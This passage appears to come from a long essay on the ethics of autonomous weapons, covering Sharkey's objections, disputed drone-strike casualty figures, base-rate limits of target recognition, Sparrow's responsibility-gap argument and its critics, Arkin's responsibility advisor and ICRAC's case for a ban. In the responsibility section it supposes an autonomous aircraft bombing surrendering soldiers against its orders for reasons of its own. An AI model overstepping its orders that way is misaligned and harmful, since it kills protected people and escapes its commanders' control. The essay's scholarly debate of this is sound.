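Sharkey spoke at a meeting in London on 3 August 2009, less than two weeks after the Pentagon press conference on the Flight Plan. In *Call for debate on killer robots*, Palmer (2009) reported for the BBC that Sharkey wanted an international debate before decision-making robots were developed any further. Sharkey said that robots able to decide "where to kill, who to kill and when to kill" were high on every military agenda, and that technology able to tell friend from foe reliably was at least 50 years away. He was glad that the Flight Plan raised ethical questions, since earlier American plans had not.

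Palmer also quoted Nigel Mills of QinetiQ, a British defence contractor. Mills said that sending an aircraft on a mission with no further human interaction was incompatible with British rules of engagement, so the company was not working on such systems. Sharkey pointed out that Israel had already deployed one, the radar-hunting Harpy.

Sharkey's estimate of 50 years was an expert's guess about his own field. Arkin, also an expert, expected the necessary technology within 25 years, and the two bet a pint of beer on it. Arkin's deadline falls in the mid-2030s and Sharkey's no earlier than 2059, so neither has lost yet. The bet may be difficult to settle, because telling "friend from foe" covers tasks as different as recognising an allied tank and recognising an insurgent in a market.

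In a 2009 paper, Sharkey called for severe restrictions or a ban on deployment until international discussions had worked out how the weapons might pass an "innocents discrimination test". At the very least, he wanted talks on limiting their range and action. By 2012 he was calling for a prohibition on autonomous targeting by mobile robots, and ICRAC, which he had helped to found, was campaigning on the issue.

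### The strikes in Pakistan

At the London meeting, Sharkey also cited figures for American drone strikes in Pakistan. Between January 2006 and April 2009, he said, 60 attacks had killed 14 members of al-Qaeda and some 687 civilians, or about 49 civilians for each al-Qaeda member.

The numbers match those in *Drone Attacks* (Mir 2009), an article that the Pakistani newspaper The News published on 10 April 2009. It attributes them to the Pakistani authorities, who counted 701 dead, including 14 wanted al-Qaeda leaders. The article counts the other 687 as civilians, including any bodyguards and ordinary Taliban fighters. The figure of 607 that sometimes appears is probably a slip.

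Other outlets soon repeated the figures. Carlyle (2009), in *Drones "kill 687 Pakistani civilians"*, credited them correctly. Global Issues' *Errant Drone Attacks Spur Militants in Pakistan* (2009) gave the start date as January 2009, which made three years of strikes appear to have happened in ten weeks.

Later counts gave very different results.

| Count | Period | Drone strikes | Killed | Civilians | Civilian share |
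|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir | January 2006 to April 2009 | 60 | 701 | 687 | 98% |
| Leaked Pakistani record | 2006 to 2008, without 2007 | 37 | 353 | At least 138 | At least 39% |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | June 2004 to January 2009 | 51 | 410 to 595 | 167 to 332 | About 41% to 56% |
| Bergen and Tiedemann | 2006 to 2009 | Not given | 907 | 292 | 32% |
| Plaw and colleagues | 2004 to June 2010 | 144 | 1,372 | 68, plus 206 unknown | 5% to 20% |

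The leaked record comes from the administration of Pakistan's tribal areas, where local officials filed a report each evening. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Leaked Pakistani report confirms high civilian death toll in CIA drone strikes* (2013) describes a version that runs to October 2009 and lists 746 dead, at least 147 of them civilians. The record hardly mentions civilian deaths from 2009 on, although the Bureau found credible reports of them in at least 17 of the 53 strikes in President Obama's first year. The record also omits the strikes of 2007, according to the Bureau's *Get the Data* (2013), and anonymous American officials called the record "far from authoritative".

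In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Leaked official document records 330 drone strikes in Pakistan* (2014), a former official said that local agents began to record the dead as "local" or "non-local" partly because it was very difficult to say whether a dead man had been a militant. These agents had informants in the villages and could ask about the dead. If even they stopped trying to make that distinction, an engineer who wanted to train software on the Pakistani strikes would have had no reliable labels.

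The lowest estimate, from Terrorism Monitor's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA's Predator Drone Campaign in Pakistan* (2010), also has problems. The article relied on newspaper reports. It counted as civilians women, children under 13 and anyone the press identified as uninvolved, and it accepted the press's "suspected militants" as militants. It was right that Mir's total was misleading, since the individual reports in Mir's own newspaper described most of the dead as militants or suspected militants. It also cites Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann's count of 615 militants and 292 civilians, which falls between the extremes.

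An attack on 30 October 2006 shows how much depends on such rules. Missiles hit a religious school in the Bajaur district and killed more than 80 people. The local administration recorded 80 children and one man, "all civilian". Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time, later insisted that the dead were militants in training. Airwars' *The Bush Years*, which presents the Bureau's count, reproduces a newspaper's list of the dead that includes sixteen children under 13 and many more aged 13 to 17. The academics found only 68 clear civilians in the whole campaign, so they cannot have counted all of these students as civilians.

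Mir's 98% is certainly too high, and 5% is probably too low. For the years Sharkey was discussing, a figure between a third and a half fits the more careful counts best. Sharkey later became more cautious. In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), he wrote that nobody knew the true figures, and his slides for a January 2013 course, *ethical and IHL issues in military robotics*, used the Bureau's estimate of 473 to 889 civilians among at least 2,625 dead since 2004.

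These figures describe drone strikes in which people flew the aircraft, identified the targets and fired the missiles, so they do not measure what an autonomous weapon would do. They bear particularly on the intelligence behind the strikes, which Sharkey said was not keeping pace with the technology. A machine would have had to rely on the same informants and intercepted phone calls, which weakens any argument a supporter of autonomy could make that people had set a low standard for it to beat.

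The CIA also began to make what officials called "signature strikes", attacking groups because of how they behaved, without knowing who was in them. Software could easily follow such a rule, but it would repeat the rule's mistakes wherever innocent people behaved the same way.

### When fighters are rare

A few fighters among many civilians pose the same problem as a few missile launchers among many trucks. Suppose an aircraft watches a district of 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, and its software correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but it also flags 5% of the 980 civilians as fighters, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people it flags, 72% are civilians.

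The same software would do far better on a conventional battlefield. If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, it would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, so only 5% of those flagged would be civilians. A manufacturer could test it on such a battlefield, truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, and sell it to an air force that would use it where far fewer people are fighters.

To keep civilians below a tenth of the people it flagged in the first district, the software could wrongly flag no more than two of the 980 civilians there, so it would have to be right about civilians 99.8% of the time. A second look could help, but only if its errors were independent of those in the first. If the software mistakes a farmer's shovel for a rifle, it will probably do so again a minute later from nearly the same angle.

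The same arithmetic applies to human observers, but they can use other information, such as the fact that it is harvest time and everyone in the fields is carrying a tool. An aircraft can also gather more evidence before it fires. The example shows only that a percentage from a test is little help in estimating the risk to civilians without knowing how many of the people the software will examine are fighters.

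### Recognition software then and now

In the 2000s, machine vision succeeded mostly with objects. In November 2007 a driverless Chevrolet won a Pentagon race by covering 60 miles of urban roads in about four hours, according to Scientific American. Less than four years earlier, every vehicle in the Pentagon's desert race had failed. Sharkey accepted that driverless vehicles could soon carry supplies. Target recognition had also advanced, and the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System could pick a missile launcher out of a group of tanks. But the race and the weapon's test both took place on prepared ground, and neither required the software to work out which people were civilians.

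By the 2020s, armed forces were using software that had learned from examples. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a Pentagon system that finds objects in drone and satellite images. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that the corps's soldiers identified tanks correctly about 84% of the time, while the software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Newer software is probably more accurate, but tanks are among the easiest military targets to identify, because they have a distinctive shape and few civilian vehicles look like them.

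Radars are easier still to recognise because they emit a signal. Harpy compares this signal with a database of friendly radars before it attacks. But as Sharkey pointed out, it cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft battery or stands on the roof of a school. Recognising an object does not establish who is near it or using it.

A person's status, however, may have no visible sign. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to rate people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Its sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said the program marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved its use after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found about 90% of the identifications correct. The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and described the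 system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

If the error rate of 10% held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. But Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so even at that rate the program would have correctly left more than 99.8% of those who were not militants off the list. Phone records and contact lists may distinguish the groups much better than video does. It's also possible that the checkers used a broad definition of a militant. One source said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. Sharkey had complained that the law gives programmers no usable definition of a civilian, and in this account the people who labelled the data supplied their own.

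Software of this kind also estimates membership, not what someone is doing at the moment of an attack. Since the last update, a listed fighter may have surrendered or been wounded too badly to fight, and either would make attacking him illegal. Intent can be just as hard to recognise in someone who isn't on a list. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a blocked irrigation ditch, and a sharper camera would not show why he is digging.

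## The case that nobody could be held responsible

Sharkey's objections were mostly about mistakes, such as software identifying a farmer as a fighter. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who later co-founded ICRAC, raised a problem that would remain even if the software never misidentified anyone. In *Killer robots*, he imagines an autonomous aircraft that finds a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has clear orders and recognizes the surrender, but it bombs them anyway for reasons of its own. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wants to frighten other enemy troops or avenge robots the soldiers had destroyed.

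A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should stand trial when there is no pilot, and argues that for a sufficiently autonomous weapon there is no fair answer. The Flight Plan later left political and military leaders to decide who would be responsible for mistakes.

1. In a just war, someone must be able to answer for each death.
2. It is therefore unethical to use a weapon if, typically, nobody can answer for the deaths it causes.
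3. When an autonomous weapon kills for reasons of its own, the only candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it, and the machine.
4. The programmers cannot answer for the death unless they were negligent, because they could neither control nor predict the machine's choice.
5. The commander cannot answer for it, because the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
6. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a machine.
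7. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

### Why someone has to answer

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them "like vermin". The families of the dead are also entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because a court cannot try a war crime without a defendant, and armies that expect no trials have less reason to obey the law.

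Sparrow makes an exception for accidents, because in any war some people die through nobody's fault. A weapon fails his test only if it typically causes such deaths. This seems to permit an aircraft that carries out 999 attacks as its commander intended and one for reasons of its own, since the commander could be held responsible for the 999. Sparrow would reply that if the machine really chooses its targets, the commander is not responsible for any of the deaths, including the lawful ones. That is hard to believe when an officer sends an aircraft to destroy a tank column and it does so.

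### Why not the programmer, the commander or the machine

Sparrow argues that if the programmers warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. If the machine also learns from experience, its choices will come to depend on that experience as much as on the original program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

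Armed forces preferred to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this fits badly with the claim that the new weapons are "smart". Officers choose the target when they fire a gun, but an autonomous weapon chooses its own. The more freedom the machine has, the less fair it is to punish the officer who launched it for what it does.

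Sparrow considers whether the machine could be punished by docking its wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. These would be punishments only if the machine suffered in a way that people took seriously. If it later turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives. Sparrow doubts that anyone will ever build one. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, takes the idea of punishing machines more seriously.

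Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real choices, so the adults who gave the orders do not fully control what happens. But the child does not understand those choices well enough to deserve punishment for them. This would be a problem even if children were reliable, and a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will also act too independently for anyone else to be responsible for what they do, without being able to bear that responsibility themselves. An army could still name the commanding officer as responsible, but it would then risk punishing someone for events outside their control.

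### How much autonomy the argument needs

The aircraft in Sparrow's example has something like beliefs, desires and values, which it acts on and can revise. No weapon in 2007 was anything like this, and Sparrow did not claim that any was. He also conceded that if autonomy means only that nobody can reliably predict what a weapon will do, the comparison with artillery may be close enough for the commander to remain responsible.

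The concession matters because a machine can behave unpredictably without having a mind. A chess program follows fixed rules, yet its programmer usually cannot predict its next move, and nobody holds the program responsible for a bad one. Similarly, an aircraft with Arkin's governor might bomb surrendering soldiers because its software failed to detect the surrender, but not out of revenge. An officer who knew of this weakness and sent the aircraft where soldiers were likely to surrender would be to blame for the result.

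Sparrow argues that autonomy must involve more than unpredictability. Otherwise, he says, people would trust a weapon less to attack the intended targets as it became more autonomous, yet they normally expect smart weapons to be more reliable than ordinary ones. But a weapon can be unpredictable in individual attacks and still be reliable overall. Suppose 10 in every 100 artillery shells hit something they should not, while an autonomous aircraft attacks the wrong target in 2 of every 100 attacks. A commander cannot predict which shells or attacks will go wrong, but one who orders 50 attacks by the aircraft should expect about one error and can reasonably be asked to justify accepting that risk.

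Part of the argument still applies to a machine with fixed rules, because people can fairly blame a commander only for risks the commander knew or should have known about. The 18th Airborne Corps's recognition software, for example, was much worse at identifying tanks in snow. If a manufacturer hides such a weakness, the manufacturer is to blame. If nobody thought to test for it, the blame is spread over many people, each of whom can blame someone else. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, nobody is to blame. These gaps in responsibility come from ignorance, so more testing would narrow them, but no test could remove the machine's freedom, which causes the gap in Sparrow's example.

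A court might also be unable to convict anyone even when someone is morally to blame. Most war crimes require intent or at least recklessness, and an officer who accepts a small, known risk of error may be guilty of neither.

### Commanders who choose the weapon

Several philosophers replied that commanders have more control than Sparrow allows. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and argues that people can be responsible because they are in command. A commander who cannot choose the machine's targets can still decide whether to deploy it, and Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that at least one person is almost always obviously responsible for that decision.

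In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and forced them to fight. Few people would say that nobody is responsible for the killings those children carried out. The group's leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible, as are the adults who helped him. Simpson and Müller accept that children sometimes kill when no adult is to blame, as when two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in England in 1993. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out, whereas an army that launches an autonomous weapon has done both.

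This reply is convincing where the unjust killing was foreseeable. It is weaker where the machine had performed well in every test and every earlier mission, because the commander would then have had good reason to trust it. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for some deaths, but deny that this makes the weapon wrong to use.

Simpson and Müller explain this with the example of a bridge. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough was better spent elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system ought to have its *tolerance level*. For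 an autonomous weapon, public authorities would have to set this level, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. If everyone did so and the weapon still attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, that civilian's death would be a tragedy, but nobody would be to blame for it.

People who use a bridge accept its risks and benefit from it, unlike civilians in an enemy country. Simpson and Müller therefore ask what would make the risk to those civilians fair. In their example, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected.

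| Policy | Who bears the risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | All 20 million: 1 in 1 million each | 20 |
| F | 19 million: 1 in 19 million each; 1 million: 1 in 100,000 each | 11 |
| G | 10 million: none; 10 million: 1 in 1 million each | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, which seems unfair to them. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like G, removing the risk to one side's soldiers and reducing the risk to the other side's civilians. They require that those civilians be safer than they would be if the attacking force were entirely human, and that the weapons be as safe for them as technology allows.

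These conditions are stricter than Arkin's standard in one respect, because a civilian's total risk also depends on the number of attacks. But their baseline, an all-human force, is too generous to autonomous aircraft. A remotely piloted aircraft already removes the risk to its crew and keeps a person responsible for each shot. If it is also safer for civilians than an autonomous aircraft, a favorable comparison with an all-human force is no reason to prefer the autonomous one.

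By 2026 some military writers worried more that commanders would avoid responsibility than that they could not be held responsible. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, a chapter from an American defence institute, Filler (2026) writes that the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use such systems as a "pretext" for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, likewise says that commanders must answer for target recommendations they receive from artificial intelligence, even though they did not build the software.

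### States and volunteers

A state can be held responsible for deaths even when no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and the state may have to pay compensation if they break the rules. The officer who launches an autonomous weapon is a member of those forces, so the state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. Simpson and Müller also note that the law can make someone liable for a failure without blaming them, as it does with some dangerous products.

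In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner. It did not admit legal liability, and the Navy had court-martialled nobody. Compensation helps families and gives governments a reason to test their weapons, but it does not satisfy the requirement in Sparrow's first premise that a person answer for the decision to kill.

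Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer for "blank check" responsibility, agreeing in advance to answer for whatever the machines do, even with no other causal connection to it.

Blaming someone who has agreed to take the blame avoids the unfairness to the officer that worried Sparrow. The agreement would also give a general or a minister a strong personal reason to demand more tests or refuse to use the weapon. But agreeing to take the blame for an act is different from being guilty of it. If a father offers to serve his son's prison sentence, the son is still the one who committed the crime. In Sparrow's example, the relatives of the dead soldiers would have someone to punish, but that person could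 not tell them why the aircraft decided to attack.

### The responsibility advisor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) tried to build the acceptance of responsibility into the software, with a "responsibility advisor" that an operator has to go through before a mission. They replied to Sparrow that armies already used weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun, and that most people did not think this unethical. They thought the problem of responsibility could be solved if each person's part in it was explicit.

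The procedure has five steps. The operator first enters a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training, and a server checks that this person may run the mission. The operator then chooses a mission from a list that a superior has approved. Next, the screen shows, one at a time and in plain language, the mission's obligations, which are the targets the aircraft must attack. The operator has to accept each one and sees news reports of relevant cases. In the fourth step, the screen does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the software sends the rules to the ethical governor.

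The officers who write the rules of engagement and the specialists who translate them into code accept responsibility, as do the operators. If two people jointly override the governor to make the aircraft fire, they take full responsibility for the attack. The advisor first lists the laws they may be breaking, then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave this override out. A single person could stop an attack without giving an explanation.

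For a feasibility test, an experimenter played a user unfamiliar with the system and prepared two missions based on real events. One was the gathering of Taliban fighters in a cemetery that Arkin's group also used to test the governor. The other came from a video in which an American helicopter crew fired on three men planting a bomb and then received an instruction to kill the wounded one. The advisor showed the correct rules both times, including those on the treatment of prisoners. The test did not show whether operators would read the rules, understand them or act differently because of them, and the group was still running experiments on that question.

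The advisor would make it harder for people to claim afterwards that they did not know the rules, and would leave investigators a record of who approved what. But people routinely accept software licences without reading them, and an operator who has launched a hundred similar missions may treat these screens the same way. None of the five steps shows the operator how often the recognition software mistakes a bus for a military truck, which the operator needs to know to judge the risk. The typed name may also shift blame downwards, because a junior operator who refuses to sign may be disobeying a superior who has already approved the mission. Champagne and Tonkens wanted a volunteer of high standing to accept responsibility, and a junior operator under orders may not fit that description.

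The advisor does not solve Sparrow's original problem either. Arkin and colleagues left learning robots out of their discussion and allowed no learned changes to the ethical rules during a mission. The people who designed and commanded such a machine would control its "beliefs", so they would be responsible. That is a good argument about a machine with fixed rules, but Sparrow had already conceded that the commander might be responsible in that case. It does not help with a machine that acts on its own reasons. The group acknowledged that it would be naïve to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

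### Sparrow's revision

Nine years after his first article, Sparrow changed the basis of his case. In *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016), he calls the responsibility argument controversial and suspects that it depends on a richer idea of autonomy than the one he now uses. He thinks some of the weapons then in development would probably have no agency and would simply carry out the intentions of the people who launched them. He also accepts that machines might distinguish lawful targets reliably in limited settings, such as hunting submarines or attacking air defences.

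Sparrow did not accept Arkin's standard that machines need only do better than human soldiers. If a soldier carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants, the fact that other soldiers kill three does not excuse him. Sparrow thought people could demand perfect compliance from soldiers, even though soldiers often fall short. Using a machine known to fall short, he argued, was defensible only if the number of deaths was all that mattered.

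Sparrow's new argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons. If a robot does the killing, no person stands in that relation to the victim. But Sparrow recognises that the robot may be only a tool. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away does not know who is inside, and few people think that this alone makes the attack disrespectful. Launching an autonomous aircraft seems no different in this respect.

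Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no suffering but is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on what people widely believe. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and concludes that sending one expresses disrespect. He admits that this makes the case against such weapons much weaker than critics might prefer, though he thinks it strong enough to support a treaty. If people became used to the weapons, the argument would eventually stop holding. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect*, object that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, so cannot make a moral difference.

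Public hostility to the weapons clearly supports Sparrow's view about respect only when people would object even to a machine that worked perfectly. Those who oppose the weapons because they expect malfunctions might change their minds after good tests.

### What people would accept, and whom they would blame

An earlier survey, reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin 2007), comes closer to separating these reasons. As part of Arkin's Army project, Moshkina and Arkin asked roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public about robots that kill. They advertised the survey in robotics newsletters, at conferences, in online discussion groups and in the press, including The Economist. Most participants had to request a link, and 504 of the 618 people who received one responded. The researchers also wrote directly to 268 state legislators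 in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 responded. Of the 517 responses, 430 were complete enough to use.

Respondents placed themselves in the groups, and some belonged to more than one. Among them, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking. The 116 with none of these counted as the public.

One set of questions asked whether taking human life within the laws of war was acceptable in open warfare and in covert operations. The table shows the average share who agreed.

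| Group | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 68% | 56% | 33% |
| Roboticists | 65% | 54% | 31% |
| Military | 79% | 70% | 44% |
| Policymakers | 81% | 71% | 45% |
| Public | 64% | 49% | 25% |

Respondents were told to assume that the robot would obey the law. Even so, only a third accepted killing by an autonomous robot, half as many as accepted it from a soldier. This gives Sparrow's later argument some support, although respondents may not have believed that the robot would obey the law. Acceptance of autonomous robots also varied with the job, from about 85% for reconnaissance to 40% for direct combat and 30% for crowd control.

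The survey respondents also judged who would be responsible if a soldier or robot made a lethal error. They rated each party separately, and the table gives the share who called that party significantly or very significantly responsible.

| Responsible party | Error by a soldier | Error by a robot under a soldier's control | Error by an autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier | 86% | 89% | Not asked |
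| Senior military authorities | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Politicians | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| The robot's designer | Not asked | 40% | 71% |
| The robot itself | Not asked | 18% | 41% |

When no soldier controlled the robot, respondents blamed everyone else more. The share blaming the designer rose most, by 31 percentage points, and respondents with military experience blamed designers about as often as senior officers. Most people evidently did not share Sparrow's view that programmers and commanders stop being responsible as the machine becomes more autonomous. But Moshkina and Arkin asked about errors, not about a machine that deliberately commits a crime. A survey also cannot settle whether the blame would be fair, since people often want to blame someone after a death even when nobody did anything wrong. As for the robot itself, 41% called it significantly responsible and the same share said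 it was not responsible at all.

The figures describe the people who answered and cannot be generalized to Americans, soldiers or anyone else. The 82% response rate counts only people who had already asked to take part. Of the 430, 89% were men and 86% had a positive attitude to robots. Respondents from the general public were largely people who had read about the project or followed relevant discussion groups. There were so few policymakers that even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged the problem and limited their statistical tests to the roboticists, whom they had reached more thoroughly, although the roboticists had also chosen to answer.

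Another 87 people started the survey but left out information the researchers needed. About 37 of them stopped at the questions about which roles and situations were acceptable, and the researchers thought this was probably because the subject made them uncomfortable. If all 37 had answered and rejected killing by autonomous robots, acceptance would have fallen only from 33% to about 30%. The views of people who never requested a link are a larger uncertainty. Arkin also announced the survey at his own talks, so some respondents may have heard his case for these weapons shortly before answering.

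## The case for an international ban

Some critics wanted a treaty even though better software could answer many of Sharkey's objections about mistaken identity, and a machine with fixed rules would leave its commander responsible for most of what it did. Sparrow (2009), in *Predators or Plowshares*, feared that if every country pursued the advantages of unmanned weapons, all of them would end up worse off than if none had begun. He did not dispute that these weapons were useful, or that they might make parts of war more ethical.

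Suppose two rival states each decide whether to build autonomous combat aircraft. Each state rates the outcome 3 if neither builds them, 2 if both do, 4 if it alone does, and 1 if only its rival does. Building gains each state a point whatever the other does, so both build and end up with 2 instead of 3, even if every aircraft works perfectly. Arkin's standard would not count this loss, because it leaves out how likely war is.

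### The founding of ICRAC

In September 2009 Sparrow, Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control at a two-day meeting in Sheffield. They had read one another's papers and found they shared a worry about military plans for armed robots. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recall in *Armed military robots* that governments were not discussing the subject with one another.

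ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) calls for a discussion of five subjects. It asks governments to consider how armed robots might make war more likely to start, and to consider prohibiting autonomous weapons because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". For remotely piloted weapons, it suggests limits on range and armament, and on stationing them where they threaten other states. It also asks governments to consider keeping nuclear weapons off all unmanned systems and banning robot weapons in space.

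A Reaper would therefore have stayed legal, though perhaps with a shorter range and a ban on patrolling a rival's border. The founders' objection to letting a machine decide to kill applied only to autonomous weapons, but their concerns about peace also applied to remotely piloted ones.

*Campaign asks for international treaty to limit war robots* (Fleming, 2009) quotes Michael Codner of RUSI, who agreed that it would be hard to hold users responsible for unpredictable robots but thought there was still time for law and ethics to catch up.

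A year later, a majority of participants at an ICRAC workshop in Berlin endorsed a firmer text, and 21 of them signed it by name. They called it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force. They wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons and to restrict the number, payload, endurance and minimum size of remotely operated ones. They allowed exceptions where automation was long established or protected people from an immediate threat, which would probably cover a warship's gun firing at incoming missiles.

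### Banning machines that work

Mark Gubrud, an American physicist who had presented the first draft of the Berlin text, was unusually frank about how little the law of war supported a ban. His personal essay *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (Gubrud, 2012) compares a robot that can recognise armed people with a 500-pound bomb dropped on the roof of a building where civilians may be sheltering. The robot would make mistakes, but it would probably kill fewer civilians than the bomb. If poor recognition were the main problem, he wrote, the answer would be regulation and slow introduction.

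Gubrud therefore wanted governments to adopt human control as a new principle, without claiming to derive it from existing law. He thought that almost everyone abhorred the idea of machines deciding to kill, and that a campaign could draw on this. He also argued that human wars end when people decide they have had enough, whereas machines might carry on a conflict for its own sake.

Repugnance can fade with familiarity, as Sparrow later conceded about his own argument from respect. The point about ending wars is also less convincing for the aircraft the US Air Force forecast, because a government that sent them could stop sending them. But a government that suffers no losses may be slow to do so, a concern that belongs with the arguments about peace.

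### Easier wars

Sparrow argued that unmanned weapons make it politically easier to go to war by creating the illusion that nobody will die. He called the wish to protect American troops admirable, but he suspected that planners also wanted to get around the public's low tolerance for casualties, which limited how freely the United States could use force abroad. *Robot warfare* (Bowcott, 2010) describes critics who already saw signs of this in Yemen and Somalia and feared that secret drone missions there would lower the threshold for war.

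People flew all of those drones. A pilot in Nevada faces almost no danger, so this argument applies to every unmanned combat aircraft, not only autonomous ones. It also applies to some crewed aircraft, since NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing any aircrew in combat. Taken far enough, it would count against body armour, because that also protects soldiers.

Jamming largely confined remotely piloted aircraft to wars against insurgents and weak governments. Aircraft that release weapons autonomously don't need a link that can be jammed, so they would let leaders contemplate a war against a major power without risking pilots. That could be a much more dangerous temptation, although leaders could hardly expect a war without casualties, since a major power can also fire missiles at bases and cities.

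### Arms races

Altmann had worked on the physics of disarmament for 25 years. He practised *preventive arms control*, which means assessing a new weapon before armed forces depend on it and banning its development, testing and use if the dangers outweigh the benefits. He asked whether the weapon would undermine existing treaties and the law of war, make relations between rival forces less stable, or endanger people or the environment in peacetime.

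The treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe shows how old rules can fail to cover a new weapon. It counted combat aircraft whether or not they had crews, but it counted a tracked vehicle as a battle tank only if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes. A robot tank needs no room for a crew, so an army could build any number under that weight without exceeding the treaty's limit on tanks.

Altmann predicted in a London talk, recorded in British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), that other states would probably follow if the United States succeeded with armed robots. Sharkey told Bowcott that such systems were "difficult to develop but easy to copy". They were right about remotely piloted aircraft. In 2013 only the United States, Britain, Israel and Iran appeared to have armed drones in service. By 2024, according to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible*, about 40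 countries had them and about 30 were producing or developing their own.

Sparrow expected this race to lead to autonomous weapons because communication links are vulnerable and humans decide slowly, the same reasons that military planners gave. Once crewed aircraft usually lose to unmanned ones, a country at war must use autonomous weapons or accept a severe disadvantage. Unlike the planners, Sparrow treated this pressure as a reason for a treaty.

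An arms race in remotely piloted aircraft wastes money and spreads weapons, and a race in autonomous aircraft could also put unfinished software into combat. Altmann feared that states would deploy systems likely to break the law of war because they expected a rival to do so first. He thought the existing rules on distinction and proportionality should in principle rule out autonomous attack for another ten or twenty years, but he did not trust governments to wait that long. He therefore wanted the law to require a human decision for each weapons release (Altmann, 2010, *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*).

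He also wanted every remotely controlled weapon to destroy itself if it lost its link. Few air forces would accept this, since jamming alone could then destroy a whole fleet.

### Escalation by machine

Sparrow imagined armed drones circling just outside a rival's airspace for days at a time. The rival would have very little time to tell an attack from a patrol, and might send its own drones to shadow the first ones. A collision or a misunderstanding could then start a war. Even remotely piloted aircraft can create this danger, because it comes from how long they stay in the air and how close they fly to the border.

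Altmann's mechanism depends more on automation. In his scenario, two fleets of armed drones watch each other at close range during a crisis. Whichever side fires first can destroy much of the other fleet, so each side programs its aircraft to react to the slightest sign of attack. One aircraft mistakes a reflection of sunlight for a missile launch and fires. The other fleet detects a real missile and fires back, as programmed. Each fleet's response confirms the other's warning, and the exchange may be over before any general knows about it.

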